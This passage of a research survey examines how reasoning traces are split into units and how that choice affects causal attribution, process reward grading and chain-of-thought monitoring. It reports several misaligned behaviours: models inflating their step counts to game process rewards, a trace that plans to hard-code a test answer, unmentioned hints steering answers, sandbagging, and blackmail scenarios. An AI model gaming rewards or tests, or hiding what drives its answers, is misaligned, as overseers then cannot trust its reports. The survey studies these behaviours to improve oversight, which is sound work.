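effect(C) = average, over sentences in cluster C, of P(yes after the sentence) − P(yes before it)

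Judged by the average advantage of each idea, sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among the most common that strongly pushed the model towards "no". "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

Using content as the unit means choosing how similar two sentences must be to count as the same content, rather than where to divide the text. A loose standard could combine "fix the loop" with "skip the loop", while a strict one could treat two paraphrases as separate ideas.

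### Direct tests of unit size

Few studies have varied only the unit. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) compared source units of different sizes as part of a study of conversations in which a model uses tools. Its method traces a statement in a reply back through earlier turns (single messages or tool results) to find the source of its information. It computes attention for each token, sums it over each sentence, and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence.

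Tang and colleagues score sentences because attention to individual tokens is noisy and often spikes on punctuation and common words. They compared different sizes of source unit on ten conversations from each of their two benchmarks and kept sentences as the default. Twenty conversations are too few to establish which size works best for other kinds of text, and the study didn't focus on reasoning traces.

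The results of a scoring rule depend on how the text is divided. Suppose each turn is ranked by its highest-scoring sentence. A turn with one sentence that has an attention score of 0.10 ranks above a turn with two sentences that score 0.06 each. If a semicolon joined those two sentences, they would count as one sentence with a score of 0.12, and the second turn would rank higher.

The scores also depend on the unit of evaluation. With one model and one set of conversations, the method had an F1 of 81.4 for finding the right turns but only 47.0 for finding the right words within them. The researchers chose turns as the units of their graphs, arguing that smaller units would make the graphs messier and the scores harder to compare, and that it is unclear how to trace back from a fragment of a message that the model generated in one pass.

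AttriCoT works with any unit, but Wei and colleagues split their traces at blank lines and merged neighbouring steps if there were more than 100, because the computation needed for evaluation rises with the square of the number of units. A trace with 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs, while one with 400 becomes 100 groups of about four. Longer traces therefore have larger units, so comparing easy and hard problems may also mean comparing small and large units.

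The average influence of one unit on another was lower in longer traces. For one model, it was 0.21 on school mathematics, which produced the shortest traces, and 0.03 on graduate-level science questions, which produced some of the longest. The number of units could explain much of this difference. If each unit depends on about two earlier ones, n units have about 2n links among n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of units roughly halves the average score per pair. Wei and colleagues didn't divide the same traces into different units, so we can't separate this effect from real differences in reasoning using their data.

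Most of the main findings rest on a single way of cutting:

| Finding | Unit | Reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and uncertainty matter more than calculations (Bogdan and colleagues) | Sentence | A second model, again with sentences |
| Self-preservation statements have little effect on blackmail (Macar and colleagues) | Sentence, then similar sentences anywhere later | Four models, all with sentences |
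| Uncertainty is often consequential in correct traces (Du and colleagues) | Blank-line step | Several model sizes, all with blank lines |
| AttriCoT ranks influences better than attention suppression (Wei and colleagues) | Blank-line step, at most 100 per trace | Four models and five question sets, with the same cutting rule |
| Tracing back turn by turn finds more sources than a single pass (Tang and colleagues) | Turn, scored by sentence | A small test of other source units |

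Wei and colleagues ran attention suppression on units other than sentences, but only to compare its accuracy with AttriCoT's. They didn't check whether plans still mattered more than calculations.

The study by Du and colleagues is the closest to a retest of that finding, because it sorts steps separated by blank lines into similar categories. In correct traces from a small reasoning model, steps expressing uncertainty were again among those most often consequential, but so were calculations, which had scored low in *Thought Anchors*. The unit might explain the difference, since a blank-line step can contain both a calculation and the plan that introduces it, but the two studies also used different models and measures.

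Anyone who already has resamples at every sentence could run a better test with little compute, because the continuations needed to score paragraphs already exist wherever paragraph breaks are also sentence breaks. Du and colleagues have published their continuations, so other researchers could merge neighbouring steps and recalculate the advantages without running a model. Testing smaller units would require new continuations at each additional break.

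## Do units of text match units of causal influence?

The attribution studies measure how much each unit affected the answer. Many other researchers only label the units, as plans, checks or calculations, and treat the labels as an account of how the model reached its answer. That practice depends on an argument that is rarely spelled out:

1. A unit that reads as one step is one step of the process that produced the answer.
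2. A reader can tell from the text what each unit does.
3. So labelling the units shows what drove the answer.

In the example trace, "so I'll do that" reads as the decision to cheat. If the first premise is true, the model was undecided until it wrote those words. But it might have decided to cheat as soon as it noticed that 17 would pass the test, or before it wrote anything.

### Discourse links and attention

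ReasoningFlow links each unit to the earlier units that a reader judges it to depend on. If steps in the text are also steps in the computation, blocking the model's attention to a linked unit should disturb the later unit more than blocking attention to an unlinked one. Lee and colleagues tested this by checking how well high attention-suppression scores, a measure from *Thought Anchors*, identified the links. They used two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and Qwen2.5, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

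For both models and both sets of questions, the scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that ignores content and links each unit to the few units just before it.

The example trace shows why the rule is hard to beat. The ReasoningFlow analysis given earlier has seven links between units of the trace. Linking every unit to the one before it finds four of them in six guesses, and linking every unit to the two before it finds six in eleven. Real traces have more distant links, but most of their links are still short. The language model that annotated the links was also told that sources are usually close by, which may have made the rule look better than it is.

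Lee and colleagues then examined 30 pairs of units that had extremely high scores but no link. Seven were annotation mistakes. In the other 23, the units had either no connection or only an indirect one, through other units. The indirect cases are weaker evidence of a mismatch, because one unit can influence another through a third. The experiment shows that these scores and links disagree, but not which is the worse guide to what the model did.

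### Judging importance from the text

Du and colleagues asked whether a reader can tell which steps changed the outcome, rather than relying on attention scores. They first measured the advantage of each step in mathematical solutions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote with its long-reasoning mode turned off. They then showed four language models the question, the correct answer, the full solution and one step, and asked them to estimate that step's advantage.

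Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential, so the researchers used the area under the precision-recall curve to score how well each judge ranked these steps above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02 and a perfect one scores 1. The measured advantages are estimates, so even a judge that ranked steps by their true advantages would score below 1. To estimate this noise ceiling, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict labels computed from the other half, which gave a score of about 0.6. The best judge scored 0.065.

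They also trained the same four models on measured results, to produce what they call critics. The critics did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

| On held-out solutions | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' ranking score | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Noise ceiling for the ranking score | 0.51 to 0.64 | About 0.6 |
| Share of critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 8% to 16% | 55% to 60% |
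| Noise ceiling for that share | 72% | 61% to 62% |

Critics may not need much understanding to do well on wrong solutions. The model tends to invent an answer at the end of these solutions, so the step that states the final answer is often consequential, and a critic can score well by flagging such steps. The contrast between right and wrong solutions also depends on the outcome measured. The table covers the probability of reaching the solution's own final answer. For the probability of reaching the correct answer, the critics did at least as well on right solutions as on wrong ones, relative to chance, although their scores were lower overall.

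The judges had to distinguish between steps like these two from a geometry problem. In one, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. In the other, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and its chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues consider the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone, which seems too strong because the second gives a specific location for the possible error. But a reader would have to find the error to know that the location was right, and also know how likely the model was to find it without that step.

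People are poor at guessing what will be hard for a model. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 continuations at points throughout solutions to competition problems. In one case, a small model got through most of the parts people would expect to be difficult, but its chance of a correct answer rose only slightly. It had much more trouble working out one number from another and adding the two.

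These findings are stronger evidence against the second premise than against the first, because the steps may be the right size even if a judge can't rank them by influence.

### A hint with no sentence of its own

The evidence on hints bears more directly on size. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model of 14 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hints always favoured a wrong answer. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose that answer, and picked one trace for each that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then measured where the hint's influence entered the text:

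1. Cut the trace after a sentence.
2. Put the part before the cut after the same question, without the hint.
3. Sample 100 continuations and count how many give the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every sentence.

The count usually rose gradually over the whole trace. If the hint had worked through one bad step, the count would have jumped at that step. Macar and colleagues call the gradual pattern "nudged reasoning" and conclude that a monitor may be unable to find a single lie in such a trace.

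Every trace in the experiment ended in the hinted answer, so the count had to be high by the end, and only the shape of the rise is informative. A gradual rise may also be common without hints. Du and colleagues studied mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B got wrong after reasoning at length. In 59% of cases, the model's chance of giving its wrong answer rose with every step contributing less than half of the increase. In 24%, a single step contributed at least half. Measuring how much of the gradual pattern comes from the hint would require comparing the hinted traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answers.

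The hint also affected what the model left out. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. If a hint had made the example's model more willing to hard-code 17, the main difference might have been a missing fourth sentence, which a reader could detect only by comparing the trace with others.

This kind of influence can also be absent from the scores. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 anecdotes whose writers most readers had considered in the wrong. Telling the model that an expert disagreed with that verdict raised the share of answers in the writer's favour from 37% to 95%, but lowered the share of responses with any consequential step from 58% to 15%. The hint stayed in the prompt during resampling, so the model usually favoured the writer before producing its first sentence, and no sentence could add much to that preference. Macar and colleagues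 removed the hint and found its influence spread across the trace, so neither method assigns the influence to one sentence.

### Steps written after the answer has settled

A hint's influence can be spread over many steps of text. The opposite mismatch occurs when a model writes several sensible-looking steps after its answer has stopped changing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning questions. A program split the traces at line breaks, transition words and sentence ends. Its boundaries had an F1 of 0.87 against hand-annotated traces, a kind of check that few trace studies report.

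At each step, the researchers used a logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to its intermediate layers, to see which token those layers would predict. They counted the model as settled if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended heavily on the task, from 4% for one model on planning problems to 92% for another on general-knowledge questions.

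Among the mismatches their detectors found, 58.0% were steps during which the internal leaning hardly moved. Li and colleagues interpret these as text written after the model had settled. They tested whether the text mattered in two ways:

- **Cutting.** Stopping a trace at one of these steps gave answers that were 7.8 percentage points more accurate than stopping the same trace at a random step.
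- **Replacing.** Substituting other text for these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing neighbouring or random steps did more damage.

The replacement test is the more convincing of the two, because random cuts will often come before the model has settled, so cutting later would probably help even if the later steps had some effect. Both tests also cover only steps that triggered no other detector, but 68.4% of the mismatched steps in one large sample triggered more than one.

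The 61.9% figure also depends on when the text reaches the answer, which the program determines crudely by searching for the answer's characters. If the answer to the example were 17, the program would count the trace as reaching it in the first sentence, where 17 is only what the test expects. The internal measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one.

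Three language models that saw only the traces agreed well with one another but mostly failed to recognize late, idle text, putting 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category. High agreement on labels therefore doesn't show that the labels match what happened inside the model.

Text that has no effect on the answer can still matter to an overseer. For example, a model that has already chosen an answer may then write that it hopes nobody checks the code. That sentence would show no effect in tests based on the final answer, but a monitor should flag it.

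### How defenders of the match could reply

**The causal measures are noisy and favour nearby text.** This is a serious objection to the attention result, since attention suppression agreed only weakly with resampling in the study that introduced it. To support the objection, someone would need to show that among units at the same distance, such as ten steps back, those with a discourse link have larger effects than those without one. Lee and colleagues have released their data and code, so others could run this comparison.

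Noise is a weaker objection to the study of judges, because the study's ceiling already accounts for it. When Du and colleagues split their continuations into two halves, 97% to 99% of the steps that counted as consequential in one half passed the same test in the other, so the judges were missing something that could be measured reliably.

**The models in these four studies are small and open-weight.** They have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the best models today. However, in *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found idle text late in the traces of two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They could read the final answer from the models' internal activity far earlier than a monitor could infer it from the trace, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. On difficult science questions,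 the traces showed more real reasoning.

Backtracking and "aha" moments also occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal leaning shifted a lot. This is good evidence that such phrases carry information, but it concerns whole responses, so it doesn't show that the shift happened at the sentence where the phrase appears.

To show that larger models write steps that match their computation, researchers would need to repeat the tests on problems that those models sometimes fail. Comparing models on the same problems would be misleading, because a stronger model is more likely to succeed from the start, which leaves less for any step to change. Du and colleagues found that the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 25% to 39% as model size went from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Developers of closed models are best placed to run these tests, since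 outsiders often can't see the full traces.

**A better unit, or a better measure, might restore the match.** Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, give some reason to think so. They represented each problem as a graph that runs from premises through intermediate conclusions to the answer. They then trained probes, simple programs that predict a property from a model's internal activity, to recover the graph. The probes did far better than versions that saw only words or isolated statements, and the structure was clearer in larger models. Changing a small model's internal activity to fit the correct graph also corrected some of its wrong answers.

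But these graphs came from reference proofs and worked solutions, so they describe the structure of the problem more than the steps in a model's own trace. Training the probes also required examples of the correct links, which attention suppression does not need. A probe trained on links from some traces would support the first premise if it found links in other traces better than the nearest-neighbour rule does and predicted which later units would change when researchers altered an earlier one.

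Another candidate unit is an idea that recurs across many traces. Macar and colleagues compared a model's traces as it screened Black female and White male job candidates with the same résumé. On average, differences in which ideas appeared accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision, and the relationship was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% comes from a regression, so it doesn't establish that the ideas caused the difference, but resampling confirmed that some of them push the decision in one direction. Readers can also understand these ideas easily.

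A fair test would divide the same traces into several kinds of unit, apply one causal measure to all of them, and compare each kind with a rule based only on position. Researchers would have to choose the units before seeing the scores, because merging units afterwards can always produce a match. For example, a single unit containing the whole trace would account for all of the trace's influence without explaining any of it. Chen and colleagues found that most paragraphs contain one kind of mental work, but this doesn't show whether paragraphs match units of causal influence, because the finding is based entirely on how the text reads.

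### Units for reading and units for intervention

The evidence supports distinguishing units for reading from units for intervention. A unit for reading is a piece of text that a person can label or judge. A unit for intervention is whatever a researcher has to change to alter the outcome, which might be a sentence, a long stretch of text, a recurring idea or a hint in the prompt. Labels on units for reading describe what the model wrote, so a claim about what drove the answer needs a separate test.

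Units of text and units of causal influence sometimes coincide. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and forced the model to answer. In 3,119 traces from a 20-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Confidence then stayed high, even though the model often expressed doubt and rechecked its work afterwards. On harder problems, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the researchers changed 20% of the numbers before this point, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. Part of that gap may arise because they also removed the rest of the trace when they changed the earlier numbers, which left the model with no later text to help it recover.

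Scalena and colleagues studied only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5, so there was always a large rise to find. Measuring influence with forced answers also tends to give calculations more credit than the plans behind them. The sentence they identify is therefore a good place to stop a trace and save computation, but someone who wants to change the answer may need to intervene earlier.

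One unit can reasonably serve for both monitoring and attribution if it has one function, if most of the change in outcome happens between its start and its end, and if its content doesn't return when the model continues without it. In the example trace, the fourth sentence, "Wait, the user asked for a general solution", meets the first two conditions under the invented probabilities used earlier. Resampling would test the third by showing whether the model usually returns to the request later anyway. For the plan to cheat, a monitor should flag "so I'll do that", but a researcher trying to prevent the plan would do better to start from the preceding clause, which has the larger effect.

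## How the choice of unit changes step grading and rewards

Step graders, including process reward models, score whether each step is correct, which is separate from whether it influences the answer. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, steer a search while a model is still writing, or reward good steps in training. Most of these uses need a rule for combining step scores, and under most rules the result depends on how many steps the text is cut into.

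### From step scores to one score

One common kind of process reward model reads the problem x and the solution up to step t, then gives that step a score between 0 and 1. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score as

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

where f is the output of a trained network and σ converts it to the range from 0 to 1. Another kind writes a short critique of the step before judging it.

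Suppose a model explains why the function in the example trace fails on the list 4, 5, 6, 1, 1. It writes four steps, and the slashes show where each could be cut in two:

1. The list has five entries, / and the loop skips the last two.
2. The loop reads 4, 5 and 6, / which add up to 15.
3. The skipped entries are 1 and 1, / which add up to 3.
4. The test expects 17, / so the sum is short by 2.

The only mistake is the claim that 1 and 1 add up to 3. The table shows the combined score for four steps and for eight, first with a grader that gives 1 to right steps and 0 to the wrong one, then with a less certain grader that gives 0.95 and 0.2.

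| Combining rule | 4 steps, marks | 8 steps, marks | 4 steps, less certain | 8 steps, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Sum | 3 | 7 | 3.05 | 6.85 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Position of first error | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

If the solution's score is the mean of its step scores, dividing it into finer steps halves the amount by which the mistake lowers that score. Multiplying the step scores instead means that every extra step lowers the total unless the grader gives that step a 1. A flawless 35-step solution with each step scored at 0.95 would then score slightly lower than the four-step solution with the mistake.

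The minimum looks safe only because this grader never rejects a correct step. If a grader sometimes rejects correct steps, splitting claims leads to more false alarms because there are more steps to grade.

### How benchmarks set the size of a step

*ProcessBench* (December 2024) is a benchmark in which graders give the position of the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, or −1 if every step is right. Grading stops at the first error because accumulation errors, which follow soundly from an earlier mistake, are hard to mark.

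The solutions came from many models, which divide their work differently, so the benchmark's creators reformatted them to make the steps more even in size. Researchers were still doing this in May 2026. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, reports that uneven steps made it hard to give annotators a single standard. A manual check of 360 samples showed that reformatting made the steps more uniform and left fewer logically incomplete. It also changed under 1% of the content, and the researchers dropped every solution whose final answer had changed.

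Reformatting makes the human marks more consistent but also makes the test easier to interpret than real use. A grader that does well on uniform steps may do worse on the uneven ones that a model writes unprompted.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (February 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which uses much larger units. Its 1,236 long traces average 4,418 tokens in 16 sections, or about 276 tokens per section, six to ten times the length of the blank-line steps in *TRACES*. Annotators marked whether each section tries a new strategy, whether it helps reach the right answer, and whether it contains errors.

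Larger sections keep an attempt and its outcome together, so graders don't have to judge a line like "Let me start over" on its own. But a larger unit is also more likely to contain a mistake, so the share of wrong sections in one study can't be compared with the share of wrong sentences in another.

A different approach is to have the model mark its own steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, instructed models to number their steps and put one logical operation in each. This avoids rewriting the solution afterwards, but relies on every model dividing its reasoning into operations in the same way.

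### The case that "step" is poorly defined

In their survey, Zheng and colleagues argue that the field has no principled way to decide where a logical thought begins and ends. Most process reward models use fixed rules, such as cutting at newlines, that can conflict with the structure of the reasoning. The survey's main example is code, where lines depend on each other and sit inside larger blocks. Scoring every line adds noise and separates lines from their context, while scoring whole functions loses the detailed feedback that step grading is meant to provide.

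A line of code that makes a loop stop two entries early looks like a bug, but the function is correct if the next lines add the last two entries separately. A grader that scores the first line without seeing the later ones may penalise a valid step because of where the trace was split.

The survey proposes three directions for research. Models could learn to produce special tokens that mark the end of a step. Graders could work at several scales, checking syntax in small pieces and logic in whole blocks. Or a separate critic could continuously monitor the model's internal activity and intervene when the reasoning goes wrong, which would remove the need for steps.

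Learned boundaries could follow the reasoning better than newlines do, but they would need training examples, and someone would have to decide where the boundaries in those examples go. Some methods, such as AdaptiveStep (2025), avoid this by using the model's own confidence to place boundaries, but they have the same problem with synonyms as entropy rules. Learned boundaries also have a more serious problem if the model that places them is the one whose steps are being scored.

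### Step inflation

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, ran into this problem while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They first taught it to put tags around each step. For every training problem it then wrote 16 solutions, and a grader with 14 billion parameters explained and marked each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. One version of the reward was

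reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0, and a solution in the wrong format gets nothing.

As training went on, the reward and the number of steps both rose steadily, with the model splitting simple operations into many small ones. Rahman and colleagues show two correct solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The answer is 70. The model reached it in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and in 39 steps after 270 rounds. The longer solution used one step to state that the first number is written in base b and another to state the same of the second.

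The longer solution also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the grader marked one step as wrong, the reward would fall by 0.4/39, or about 0.010. In a 19-step solution, the same mark would lower the reward by 0.021.

These small amounts can matter because the training method compares the 16 solutions with each other and divides the differences by their standard deviation. When all 16 get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of correct steps, so a difference of 0.01 can have a large effect on what the model learns.

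This reward led to the lowest accuracy on competition problems of the four ways of using the grader that the researchers compared. Another method updated the model on a step only if the step's mark agreed with the result for the whole solution, and it also inflated the number of steps. As solutions grew longer, the grader missed more of their errors, so nearly every step in a successful solution counted as good.

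A third method produced the opposite behaviour. It scored each step +1 or −1 and divided that score by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 0.05 in a 20-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. The model learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of tags. The grader still treated the text as several steps, but it usually marked the first one correct, which was enough to earn the full step reward.

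### Which rules are harder to game

In all three cases, the model could change its reward by changing the number of steps, without reasoning any better. Adding trivial steps raises the mean score, just as adding trivial claims raises a factuality score. It also raises the sum when the scores are positive. Multiplying the scores instead encourages the model to write fewer steps.

Scoring a trace by its lowest step score removes the benefit of padding, since adding a trivial step can't raise that score. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 method called PURE that uses the minimum for this reason, after its developers found that summing step scores encouraged reward hacking. Using the minimum may still encourage a model to merge steps, because a grader then has fewer chances to object and may overlook a mistake in a long passage.

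Rewarding only the grader's overall verdict removes the step count from the reward formula. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, this gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 38% for a reward based on the known correct answers. Models could still exploit the reward until the researchers restricted the format. They included the solution to an unrelated problem they could already solve, and the grader gave full marks. The overall verdict also doesn't show which step to change during training. The method that updated only steps whose marks agreed with the result reached 44.0%, the highest of the four, although it needed a penalty on steps to prevent inflation.

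Another option is to take the step boundaries out of the model's control. A separate program could merge restatements with their neighbours, or count only steps that derive something new. This would be harder to exploit, but the program would make mistakes, and training might teach the model to exploit them. Splitting at blank lines, numbers or tags leaves the model in control, because it writes them. Splitting by sentence or clause helps only a little, since the padding in the 39-step solution consists of complete sentences.

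A reward can also be designed so that its total doesn't depend on how the text is divided into steps. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to predict the final score at every token. Each token's contribution is the change in that prediction, and a step's contribution is the sum of its tokens' contributions, as with advantages.

The training made the intermediate predictions much more useful. Given the first halves of two responses, the largest model picked the better response 88.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. However, Nikulkov notes that the score predicts how a response will turn out, not the quality of the text so far. A wrong step that the model usually recovers from would lower the score very little. On ProcessBench, the method scored 44.9, below the 78.3 of a larger model trained on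 step labels.

### Errors that the answer never uses

The mistake in step 3 of the invented solution doesn't affect the answer, because step 4 subtracts 15 from 17 and the 15 comes from step 2. A flat list of marks (right, right, wrong, right) doesn't show which earlier result step 4 uses. If step 4 had used the 3 from step 3, the first three marks would be the same, but the mistake would have made the answer wrong.

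In a graph that links each step to its premises, a program can follow the links backwards from the conclusion and collect every step they reach. Any wrong step in that collection contributed to the stated argument for the answer. A step's position in the list is a poor substitute for these links, because an error immediately before the conclusion can be irrelevant, while an error at the beginning can support everything after it.

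Lee and colleagues used their ReasoningFlow graphs to trace whether erroneous steps led to a final answer. They studied three reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with a language model judging whether each step was correct. On average, 14.4% of the erroneous steps led to a wrong final answer, 6.0% led to a correct one, and 79.6% did not connect to any final answer.

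These averages give equal weight to each combination of model and question set, although the number of errors in each ranged from 61 to 3,398. Pooling all the errors gives 11%, 6% and 83%. The pattern was weaker for GPT-OSS on competition mathematics, where 33% of errors led to a wrong answer. Models without special reasoning training ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3 to 63% for Qwen2.5 on the same problems.

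The figure for unused errors is the most reliable of the three. The researchers inspected 30 of these errors by hand, and a missing link explained only 10% of them. Most belonged to approaches the model abandoned, steps it later corrected, or assumptions it rejected. When a different language model annotated DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the unused share barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that led to wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share that fed into correct ones rose from 3.7% to 9.2%.

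Some of the steps counted as errors may also be correct. In a manual check of 153 of them, about 20% were correct. If a correct step like this supports a correct answer, it is counted here as an error that didn't prevent the correct answer, so the 6.0% could be too high.

Unused errors are a problem for any rule that rejects a solution because of one bad step. On the science questions, QwQ's traces averaged about 17 erroneous steps each. Scoring each trace by its worst step would give nearly all of them the lowest score, including those with sound final arguments. Scoring by the worst step that the conclusion depends on would be more informative, but it requires the graph.

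Step graders trained on ordinary solutions also have trouble with traces. Lee and colleagues found that between 24% and 51% of the errors flagged by a leading process reward model were in plans or reflections, which can't be errors under the ReasoningFlow scheme. That model also accepts only 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average DeltaBench trace contains.

### Finding the first error

Looking for the first error avoids having to choose a rule for combining step scores, but it makes the exact step boundaries more important. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 very hard physics questions. They combined the judgements of physicists and language models to locate the first false step, and found errors in 107 solutions, including 24 that still reached the right answer.

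Eight language models then looked for the errors and, on average, named the exact step in 26.1% of the faulty solutions. When the researchers also supplied the correct answer, the figure rose to 37.9%. The models failed to notice that a solution was faulty in 16.5% of cases, down from 38.3%, but they placed the error too late in 34.7% of cases, up from 20.9%. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion.

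People also struggled to agree on exactly where a solution first went wrong. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on its first wrong step. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. Either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first error, which suggests that larger units would improve agreement.

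Larger units would also make lucky guesses more common. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by accepting any flag within one step of the error. When the models weren't given the correct answer to the problem, their success rate rose by 11 percentage points, but the rate expected from placing the same flags at random rose by 14. After correcting for chance, their skill was almost unchanged, at 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 within one step. Any improvement in locating errors after merging steps therefore needs to be compared with random placement on the same units.

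The researchers also had the models judge each solution one step at a time, without seeing later steps, and counted a solution as faulty if a model flagged any step. The share of errors located exactly fell to 19.6%. The weakest model flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, as would happen if it wrongly flagged 16% of the steps in ten-step solutions. The best model flagged only about 3%, so only a strong grader can work with many small steps.

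Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, only two had a serious flaw in the argument for that answer. The other errors were in side remarks, in attempts that the model repaired or abandoned, or in calculations that didn't affect the result. Finding the first error therefore helps check whether everything in a solution is true, but someone deciding whether to trust the answer also needs to know whether the argument for it depends on that error.

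## How the choice of unit changes what monitors find

A monitor looks for misbehaviour rather than mistakes, but it can also give either one verdict on the whole trace or a verdict on each unit. Developers usually have to combine unit verdicts into one for the trace, because they have to decide whether to block an action or call in a reviewer. The simplest rule is to flag a trace if the monitor flags any unit in it. The number of units then affects how much misbehaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

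### One verdict on the whole trace

In OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, the monitor gives one verdict per trace. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three types. Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Process evaluations concern how the model solved a problem, and outcome-property evaluations concern some feature of the result. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

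The intervention evaluations show why it would be hard to ask monitors for a location within a trace. Researchers sample the model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Suppose a hint raises the share of runs that give the hinted answer from 20% to 80%. About three quarters of the hinted answers are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones, let alone which sentences in those traces the hint affected.

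These comparisons are noisy even for whole traces. In a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to problems where the change appeared to have an effect only by chance. They now use 60% of the samples to choose which problems to keep and the rest to score them.

A monitor that judges the whole trace can also reach a verdict when the text has gaps. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow this trace if it can supply the missing fact.

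Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a yes-or-no verdict for *AutoMonitor-Bench* because they wanted to minimise ambiguity in the annotation and produce labels that people could trust. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses, some with traces and some without, in which one response misbehaves and the other doesn't. They didn't address where the misbehaviour occurs or the smallest set of steps responsible for it, and they point out that real monitoring isn't inherently binary.

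How they built the pairs explains the choice. For sycophancy, they kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without a misleading cue and gave the cued wrong answer with it. This comparison shows that the cue changed the answer, without anyone having to find the sentence where the change happened.

Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that required monitors to quote evidence for each accusation. For explicit safety violations, monitors missed fewer cases but raised many more false alarms, perhaps because they over-interpreted passages that were easy to quote. Quoting made little difference for sycophancy and bias. The researchers suggest that such misbehaviour is often spread across the context, so there may be no single passage to quote.

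### Labels on each sentence

Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025) used the sentence as their unit in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*. They collected traces from four open models responding to about 500 harmful prompts, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label each of the 52,473 sentences. Each sentence could have up to three of the twenty labels, and had 1.27 on average.

| Group | Labels | Times assigned |
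|---|---|---|
| Working on the problem | State a fact; plan the next step; express uncertainty; summarise; correct a detail | 23,196 |
| Assessing risk | Flag the prompt as harmful; state a safety, legal or ethical concern | 14,969 |
| Responding safely | Intend to refuse; suggest a safe alternative; consider a harmless reading | 11,709 |
| Complying with harm | Detail a harmful method; note a risk while doing so; intend to comply | 8,118 |
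| Interpreting the request | Speculate about the user's motive; rephrase the prompt; suspect a test | 6,777 |
| Miscellaneous | Filler; other | 1,851 |

Only 168 sentences (0.3%) in these traces expressed an intention to comply with a harmful request, while 7,221 gave details of a harmful method. A monitor that looked only for sentences like "so I'll do that" would have found very little.

The labels appear to correlate with how harmful the final response is. Responses tended to be more harmful when the reasoning gave details of a harmful method (an effect of 1.28 standard deviations) and less harmful when it suggested a safe alternative (1.45).

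Chacón Menke and colleagues used the labels to look for the same behaviours in a model's internal activity. For each label, they averaged the activity over sentences with the label and subtracted the average over sentences without it. Activity that points in the resulting direction suggests that the behaviour is present. On sentences held back for testing, the directions separated the two groups best in the model's middle layers.

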